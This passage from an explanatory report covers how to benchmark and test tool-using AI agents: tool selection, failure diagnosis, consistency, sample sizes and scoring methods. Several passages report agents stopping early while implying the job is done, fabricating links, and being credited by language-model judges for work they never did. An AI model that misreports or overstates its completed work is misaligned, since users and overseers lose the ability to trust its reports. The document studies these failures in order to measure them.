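| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

The paper's text gives GPT-5 a higher score for dependencies, 0.76, but the tables are more trustworthy because they agree with one another. They list GPT-5 at 0.627 on single-server tasks and 0.676 on the others, which averages to 0.65 when weighted by the number of tasks.

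All 20 models scored lower on dependencies than on choosing suitable tools. Similarly, TaskBench found that models identify links between tools less accurately than they identify the tools. The 20 models' scores are marks from the judge, not success rates, so GPT-5's 0.65 doesn't mean that it broke a dependency in 35% of tasks. The judge may also mark one aspect more strictly than another. It receives the dependency analysis that o4-mini produced when writing the task, so an agent that found a different workable order might lose marks.

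GPT-5's score for suitable tools was only slightly lower with two or three servers (0.75) than with one (0.78). Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 0.72 to 0.66, and Amazon's small Nova Micro from 0.55 to 0.45. The single-server and multi-server groups contain different tasks, so the number of servers may not be the only cause. GPT-5 is the newest major model in the comparison, so the results don't directly measure the models of 2026.

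### Finding the tools but not finishing the job

*The Tool Decathlon*, or Toolathlon, tests agents on work such as updating a database, where every record has to end up correct. After each of its 108 tasks, a script checks the state of the software. The model has access to between 28 and 128 tools, 70 on average. Almost all of them come from servers that the task needs, so the unneeded tools mostly belong to the right applications.

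The requests are much terser than those in MCP-Bench. In one, the user has received emails accepting some research papers and asks the agent to "update my personal page". The agent has to find the page's code on GitHub and decide which files to change. In another, the agent has to enter the results of a security audit in a sheet named "Week3", and only the sheets for the first two weeks show what format to use.

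Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, averaging a 38.6% success rate over three attempts at each task, followed by GPT-5 with 30.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded all three times on 20.4% of the tasks, once or twice on 31.5%, and never on 48.1%. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have passed all three attempts on only 5.8% of them (0.386³), so it does some tasks more reliably than others. These scores are from late 2025, and later models would very likely do better.

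The failures that the paper describes show how a run can go wrong after the agent has found the right applications:

- A user wanted the most accurate of several versions of an AI model uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing such models. The folders contained no accuracy scores. Claude Sonnet 4 realized that it had to run the evaluation itself, and it chose the right version. It then left out the images that the model's description page needed.
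- Grok Code Fast 1 had to analyze hit songs for every year of the 1940s. After 66 turns it had finished 1940, and it told the user that the same steps would work for the other years.
- Claude Sonnet 4 had to collect the tasks of more than ten developers and list them in Notion. It entered 91 of the 116.
- DeepSeek-V3.1 had to add license information to pages on Hugging Face. The Hugging Face tools couldn't edit pages, but the agent could have done it with a terminal command or a short program, using an access token that the user had pointed out. It reported the correct license and left the pages unchanged.

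Only DeepSeek-V3.1 clearly failed to choose a tool. The obvious application lacked the operation, so the model had to identify a general-purpose tool that could replace it. On the Notion task, Grok Code Fast 1 and Claude Sonnet 4 had suitable tools but used them too few times. Comparing tool sets can't detect such failures, because a tool counts as found after one call even if the job needs ten.

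More reasoning before each call doesn't seem to help. GPT-5 scored 29.0% at a higher reasoning setting, slightly less than at its normal one. Task length doesn't fully explain difficulty either. When the researchers divided the tasks into three groups by how many turns models took, the longest group was no harder than the middle one. They suspect that models often stop before they have looked at enough of what is available. High rates of early stopping on MCP-Atlas suggest the same for models such as GPT-5.4.

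### Why high and low scores can both be right

The best score is 88.1% on MCP-Atlas and 38.6% on Toolathlon, but different models achieved these scores about a year apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model with the best Toolathlon score, scored 59.5% on MCP-Atlas. Better models therefore account for 28.6 points of the 49.5-point gap, and differences between the tests account for the other 20.9.

More recent models' scores differ even more between tests. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), includes AutomationBench scores among its results for professional work. The table compares them with the same models' MCP-Atlas scores, in percent.

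| Model | MCP-Atlas | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2 | 31.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8 | 26.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.3 | 17.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8 | 18.1 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench. The four models in the table are within six points of one another on MCP-Atlas, while on AutomationBench the best scored almost twice as much as the worst. MCP-Atlas has become too easy to separate the leading models well. OpenAI's figures don't show why agents fail on AutomationBench, so Claude Fable 5.1's score of 31% doesn't show that it picks the wrong tools on the other 69% of tasks.

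The reasons are clearer for Toolathlon, and one is the number of steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, completes ten steps without a mistake in 60% of cases and 20 steps in 36%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 59.5% on MCP-Atlas, where the reference solutions average 9.8 tool calls, and 38.6% on Toolathlon, where it averaged 20.2 turns. Length alone could produce similar scores, but the close match is partly luck, because a turn can contain several calls, agents can correct some mistakes, and the typical MCP-Atlas task takes only three to six calls, according to Scale AI's website.

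The standard of success also differs. Suppose an agent has to email the deck to eight colleagues and forgets one. If each colleague counted as one claim, the agent's coverage would be 7/8 (0.875), which passes under the MCP-Atlas rule. A script like those in Toolathlon would mark the whole task as failed because one email was missing.

Other low scores also depend on the scoring method. WildToolBench's 15% is the rate of completing four tasks in a row, and AppSelectBench measures agreement with one set of answers. MCP-Atlas comes closest to measuring whether a model can work out which tools a clear goal needs, and the best models now succeed on almost nine in ten of its tasks. The client visit also requires the agent to change the right slides and reach every colleague, and the Toolathlon results are the better guide to that part of the job.

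## Testing whether a system can be trusted

Benchmark scores reflect other people's tools, requests and grading rules, so a company that wants an agent to prepare its client visits needs to test the agent with the company's own applications. Testing it on one or two hundred goals can show roughly how often it succeeds and which part needs repair when it fails.

### Building the test set

OpenAI's *Optimize Metadata*, a guide for developers who connect applications to ChatGPT, recommends starting with a labeled "golden prompt set" of direct, indirect and negative prompts. Direct prompts name the product, indirect prompts describe only the result the user wants, and negative prompts describe jobs for another tool. For a calendar application, these might be "Check Outlook Calendar for Thursday's client visit", "Who is coming to see us on Thursday?" and "Remind me to buy milk". The developer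 notes the expected behavior for each prompt, then records which tool the model chose and what inputs it supplied.

In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Golden prompt set for ChatGPT Apps*, one developer reported that an app appeared when the user named it but rarely when the user only described the goal. The same app worked in a separate testing program. This is a single anecdote, but it's a good reason to test in the product people will use.

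OpenAI's advice helps developers test whether a model picks their application. Testing a whole agent also requires goals that the agent should ask the user about before acting, and goals that no available tool can meet. Testers can base all of these goals on the client visit.

| Request and situation | Correct behavior |
|---|---|
| "Find Thursday's client in Outlook, put the new prices in their PowerPoint deck and email it to my team." | Deliver the deck |
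| "Make sure my team has a deck with the new prices for Thursday's client." | Deliver the same deck |
| The same unnamed request, with two client visits on Thursday | Ask which client |
| The same unnamed request, with no tool for sending anything | Update the deck and say that it can't send it |

The last three rows use identical wording and differ only in what the agent finds, so an agent that always asks or always goes ahead will fail some of them. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) likewise varies the tools, adding two to ten similar but irrelevant ones to some tasks and breaking tools in others. It also includes tasks that the model should refuse.

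People who don't know the tools' names should write the test requests that don't name a tool. Otherwise the requests will include the developers' vocabulary, as they did in AppSelectBench. Real requests from support messages or search logs are even better.

Each goal needs a record of the final result, any forbidden actions and every set of tools that would achieve it. Nobody will think of every set in advance, so if an agent succeeds with an unexpected one, a person should check it, add it to the record and rescore all the systems. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead adjusted the tasks and tools in *MCPAgentBench* until each task had a "unique solution". This makes scoring easy but removes the overlap between tools that makes real choices difficult.

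Someone other than a test's author should also check its answers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test, because an earlier review had found errors such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions.

OpenAI advises changing one part of a tool's description at a time and rerunning the whole set of test prompts after each change. It also suggests getting negative prompts right before tuning the tool to respond to a few more requests. After many rounds, the descriptions may fit the test prompts better than they fit other requests. Developers can check for this with a second set of goals that they never use for tuning.

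### Finding the cause of failures

A single success rate doesn't show what to repair. Running the same goals under four conditions, each with more help than the one before, separates the main causes of failure. The goals should not name the applications or tools they need, and should be achievable with the available tools without the system asking the user a question. The scores below are invented.

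| Condition | Goals completed | Gain over the previous condition |
|---|---|---|
| Full catalogue, which the agent must search | 62% | |
| Required tools plus distractors | 74% | 12 points |
| Required tools only | 81% | 7 points |
| Required tools, with the steps named | 88% | 7 points |

In this example, the system loses 12 points in search, 7 in choosing among distractors, and 7 in working out the steps. It loses the last 12 through execution errors, such as entering a wrong price or emailing only half the team. Perfect search would raise the score only to about 74%, so a company that needs 90% has to improve something else as well.

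The distractors should be tools that the search usually returns, and the list should be its usual length. A few random distractors would make the second condition too easy, and evaluators would mistake errors in choosing among similar tools for search errors.

The third condition also contains a hint. An agent that sees contact lookup among only five tools can guess that it needs to look up addresses. The estimate of 7 points for working out the steps is therefore probably too low, and the two gains above it include some of that difficulty. The logs can help separate the two problems because they show whether the agent searched for a contact tool and got bad results or never searched for one.

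The fourth condition is needed because some models in *The Tool Decathlon* didn't make full use of their tools unless the instructions explained how and when to use them.

The comparison works only if the goals need tools. *ToolMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turned the steps of worked mathematics problems into more than 12,000 small tools. It tested models with only the required tools, with those tools plus five distractors, and with only the distractors.

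| Model | Required tools | Required tools plus distractors | Distractors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Claude 4.6 | 98.4% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% |

GPT-5 called a tool on only 3.9% of the problems when it had the right tools, and on 0.3% when it had only distractors. It solved the rest by itself, so although bad tool lists seem to barely affect its score, that score is little evidence of how it chooses tools. A fifth run without any tools identifies the goals the agent can complete unaided, which don't belong in the comparison.

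When four full runs cost too much, the logs of one run can give a rougher breakdown. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 720 indirectly worded tasks where it had to find tools by keyword search. The model found 75.2% of the required tools, called 68.0%, and made 66.0% of the required calls with the right inputs. Failure to find tools therefore accounts for about 25 of the 34 percentage points lost.

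The test may understate errors in tool choice. Whenever the agent called a tool that wasn't in the reference answer, it got a failure message with a prompt to reconsider, so it could keep trying until it found the expected one. Real software would often return a plausible result instead.

A language model judged 68.1% of the final answers fully correct, slightly more than the share of required calls that the agent made correctly. The judge must have accepted some answers that lacked required calls, because otherwise the first figure could not exceed the second. In one run, the agent had to find a fact about the number 42, some resources on diversity and an example of a word in use. It ran one broad search, found only a dictionary tool and invented links to the diversity resources.

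The researchers then gave the agent written lessons from its earlier successes and failures. With these lessons, it searched separately for each part of a request more often, found 81.1% of the required tools and got 73.2% of the answers right. This improved the stage where the most had been lost.

Log reviewers should assign each failure to its earliest cause, as *ToolRobustBench* (2026) does. An agent that never finds the contact lookup tool may later send the deck to a wrong address. Counting that as an email error would lead the company to fix the email call instead of the agent's search for tools.

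### Measuring the cost of vague wording

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known comparison of plain and indirect wording. It covers 1,228 working tools in ten domains, such as travel, finance and music. For each of 2,000 sets of tool calls, it includes a plain request that states what is needed and an indirect one that only implies it. The models received all the tools in the relevant domain, usually about a hundred, and had to list the calls they would make. The table gives exact match and recall in percent.

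| Model | Exact match, plain | Exact match, indirect | Recall, plain | Recall, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 84.6 | 44.5 | 85.5 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1 | 44.2 | 85.4 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 83.3 | 43.9 | 83.6 | 66.9 |
| o4-mini | 82.3 | 37.6 | 83.0 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.7 | 15.5 | 82.5 | 58.9 |
| Claude 3.7 | 67.6 | 13.5 | 74.6 | 55.4 |

Indirect wording roughly halved the best models' exact-match scores. Recall fell much less, so the models still found about two-thirds of the required tools but found the complete set less often. All these models date from 2025.

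The 40-point drop may not be due only to leaving out tool names, because the two versions also differ in other ways in the published examples. One plain request asks for hotel reviews from Priceline. The indirect version asks for guest feedback from "a major U.S. hotel aggregator", which could equally be Hotels.com, another service in the catalogue. The expected call also contains a hotel ID that appears in neither version, although the researchers checked by hand that each request covered every input.

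In another pair, the plain request is for the search suggestions that two shops offer for "red office chair" and "bikini top". The indirect version comes from someone who is moving on a tight budget and wants to see "the top few comparable picks". The expected tools return search suggestions and a list of categories, but no products. An agent that looked up real chairs would fail the test, even though it would help this person more.

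When models confuse similar tools, the errors that He and colleagues describe also include both clear mistakes and defensible choices. In one clear mistake, a model asked for hotel amenity codes chose a list of Airbnb amenities. In another case, the user wanted "a quick read on recent air pollution", and the model lost the point for choosing current data over historical data, although the request can reasonably be read that way.

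Other errors come from ignoring a tool's inputs. When a user asked for airports in France, the model picked a tool that returns every airport in its database and can't filter by country, even though a suitable tool with a country filter was available. The paper doesn't count the errors of each type, so it's unclear how much of the drop comes from disputable answers. Leaving the tools unnamed probably accounts for only part of the drop.

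On the same benchmark, the search method made a large difference. When Claude 4 worked as an agent with one shortlist of 20 tools, chosen from the user's words, it got 88.6% of the plain requests exactly right but only 3.1% of the indirect ones. With a new search before each step, it got 47.2% of the indirect ones right. A company should therefore test the search procedure its product uses.

A company can run a cleaner comparison by writing two versions of a request that differ only in whether they name the tools. Before the test, someone who hasn't seen the named version should read the unnamed one and write down what result the user wants. If that differs from the result requested in the named version, the company should rewrite the pair.

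Suppose the agent attempts 100 goals in both versions, with these invented results.

| | Unnamed version succeeds | Unnamed version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Named version succeeds | 73 | 12 |
| Named version fails | 3 | 12 |

The agent completes 85 goals with the tools named and 76 without, a drop of 9 points. The 85 goals with the same result in both versions say nothing about the effect of wording. If wording made no difference, each of the other 15 would be equally likely to fail in either version. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 is then

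p = 2 × [C(15,0) + C(15,1) + C(15,2) + C(15,3)] / 2¹⁵ = 2 × 576 / 32,768 ≈ 0.035,

where C(15,k) is the number of ways to choose k goals out of 15. This calculation, the exact McNemar test, suggests that the drop is probably not due to chance. Its size remains uncertain, with a 95% range from about 2 to 16 points. Treating the results as two unrelated groups of 100 goals would give a p of about 0.11, so pairing makes the same number of runs more informative.

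Reports comparing two versions of a system should count the tasks that only one version solved, separately for each version, since the average can hide a lot of change. *OntoPlan* (2026), which describes a planning system for robots, gives both counts for 150 tasks. Removing one component lowered the success rate by only 2 points, but the outcome changed on 23 tasks: 13 succeeded only with the component and 10 only without it (p = 0.68). When another component was removed, 87 tasks succeeded only with the full system and one only with the reduced system.

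On some goals, an agent's result would change even if it saw the same words twice, while on others it changes because of small differences in phrasing. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents five rewordings of each task and found that some models were much more sensitive to rewording than others. A third version of the request, reworded but with the tool names kept, separates the effect of rewording from the effect of leaving out the names.

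### Repeating each goal

An agent that succeeds 95% of the time can still be unreliable over repeated use. If it prepares a client visit every week and each run is independent, it has only a 66% chance of getting through eight weeks without a failure (0.95⁸).

How often an agent with a 95% average success rate completes the same goal eight times in a row depends on how its failures are distributed. If every attempt at every goal has an independent 95% chance of success, the agent completes about 66% of goals all eight times. If it always completes 95 goals out of 100 and never completes the other five, the figure is 95%. The second agent is easier to use because its users can learn which five goals to handle themselves.

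Real agents fall between these extremes. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that 22.5% of model-task combinations had both successes and failures across repeated runs of Toolathlon. The rest either always succeeded or always failed, and because the tasks are so hard, many of them must have always failed.

The only way to know is to run each goal several times. Rabanser and colleagues did so with 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, giving each task five runs. If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, they score its consistency as

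(2p − 1)².

Five successes out of five score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so the measure is meaningful only alongside the success rate.

By this measure, even the newest models were only moderately consistent, and larger models were often no more consistent than small ones. The agents tended to take the same types of action in each run but in a different order. The study's overall reliability score, which also covers rewording, technical faults and the models' confidence in their own work, improved only slightly over two years of releases, while accuracy rose much faster. Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for a general trend, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a model with a high success rate is consistent.

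Running the same request several times can also help flag likely errors when there is no answer key. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran 19 tasks ten times each on six models from 2024 and 2025. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity of tool sequences across runs averaged 0.89 for clear requests and 0.79 for ambiguous ones, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". When a model used nearly the same sequence every time, 90.2% of its runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when the sequence varied more.

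The scoring explains part of that gap, because a run counted as correct only if it used all the required tools. The study also found no significant link between varying inputs and failure. That may hold for the phrasing of a search, but not in general, since changing an email address sends the deck to someone else. Varying tool sequences are a useful sign that a person should look at the runs, but identical sequences are weaker evidence of success, because an agent can make the same mistake every time.

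Tests should cover technical faults separately from repeated runs and reworded requests, as *ReliabilityBench* (2026) does, because an agent may handle one of these well and another badly. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random with a probability of 20% and found that most models coped well.

### How many goals a test needs

For a success rate p measured on n goals, the 95% margin of error is about

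1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a system succeeds on 90% of 200 goals, the margin of error is about 4 points, so its true success rate probably lies between 86% and 94%. Halving the margin takes four times as many goals, so it is about 8 points with 50 goals and about 2 with 800. At a success rate of 80%, the 26 airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues kept would give a margin of 15 points, which is too wide to tell most leading models apart.

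Running the same 200 goals five times shows how steady the agent is on those goals, but not how it would do on jobs that the test leaves out, so the sample is still 200 goals rather than 1,000. Twenty versions of the client visit also provide less information than 20 different jobs. The margin of error is calculated as if the goals were a random sample of what people will ask, so each department's share of the test should roughly match its share of real requests.

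Detecting rare but serious mistakes requires larger tests. If an agent never emails the wrong person in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true error rate is about 3/n. A perfect record over 200 trials is compatible with an error rate of 1.5%, which could mean 15 mistakes a year for a team that sends 1,000 such emails annually. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without an error. Having a person approve each email is usually easier than running that many trials.

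For the same reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall average, where a few severe mistakes would have little effect. They also argue that an agent working alone needs to be more reliable than one whose work a person checks. An agent that only drafts emails can be deployed with weaker evidence of reliability than one that also sends them.

### Choosing what to score

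A test can check which tools an agent used, the steps it took or the final result. Each method misses some errors and rejects some good runs.

| What the test compares | Errors it can hide | Good runs it can reject |
|---|---|---|
| List of tools | Wrong inputs, wrong order, unfinished work | Runs with a suitable tool that isn't on the list |
| Path of calls | A final message that misreports the results | Runs in another workable order, or with a mistake that the agent corrected |
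| Outcome | Lucky guesses, needless or forbidden actions along the way | Correct results in an unexpected form |

Liu and colleagues show that two of these scores can differ widely. One requires the right tools and inputs in any order. The stricter one also requires the model to make calls one after another or in parallel exactly as the reference does. On everyday tasks with two independent calls, GPT-5 scored 73.75 on the first and 0 on the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 93.75 on both. The likely reason for GPT-5's 0, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on WildToolBench, is that it made its calls one at a time.

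Scoring an agent against a fixed path also makes it impossible to see whether the agent recovers from a mistake. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty et al., 2026) tested small and medium-sized open models on chains of up to eight tool calls. Each tool turned one number into another by a hidden formula. After one wrong choice, the model had a number that wasn't on the reference path and no way to work out the one that was. None of the 869 steps after such an error counted as correct.

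The researchers then rescored the saved runs, counting a call as right if it was correct for the number the model actually had. Under this rule, an earlier error made later steps about 15% less likely to be right for Llama-3.1-8B and 32% less likely for ALLaM-2-7B, though both estimates have wide margins of error. Under the original scoring, the reduction was 100%. Rescoring needed no new runs, so any team that keeps full logs can do the same.

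Scoring the outcome avoids these problems, but the grader can still be wrong. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts read 496 runs from four tool-use benchmarks, including LiveMCPBench and MCP-Atlas. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs, or 18.5%. Automatic checks sometimes failed agents for reaching a valid result in an unexpected way, and language-model judges sometimes accepted work that the agent hadn't done.

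The team also evaluated one setup on LiveMCPBench 23 times, and its score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. That is about the spread one would expect if each of the 95 results in a run independently had a two-thirds chance of success. A single score from such a test can't distinguish two systems that are ten points apart.

The definition of success also needs checking. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) uses a language model as judge and counts partly completed tasks in its main success rate. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) is stricter and counts a success only if the result and every step are valid.

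For most purposes, the main score should be based on the software's final state. A script can check that the deck contains the new prices and that every team member has received it. Vaghasiya and colleagues built a benchmark on this principle, in which a language model judges only qualities such as clarity and can't overturn a failed check. They report that it agreed with experts 95.5% of the time.

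Evaluators should separately count forbidden actions, such as opening salary files while making a slide deck. The list of tools the agent used can help explain why a task failed. The order of calls should affect the score only when it matters to the user, for example when the agent must ask which client is coming before it emails anyone.

People should then check a sample of the verdicts. With 200 goals and a pass rate of 90%, they can read all 20 failures and perhaps 50 of the 180 passes. If five of those 50 passes are wrong, about 18 of the 180 probably are, and the true success rate is closer to 81%, or higher if the readers also overturn some failures.
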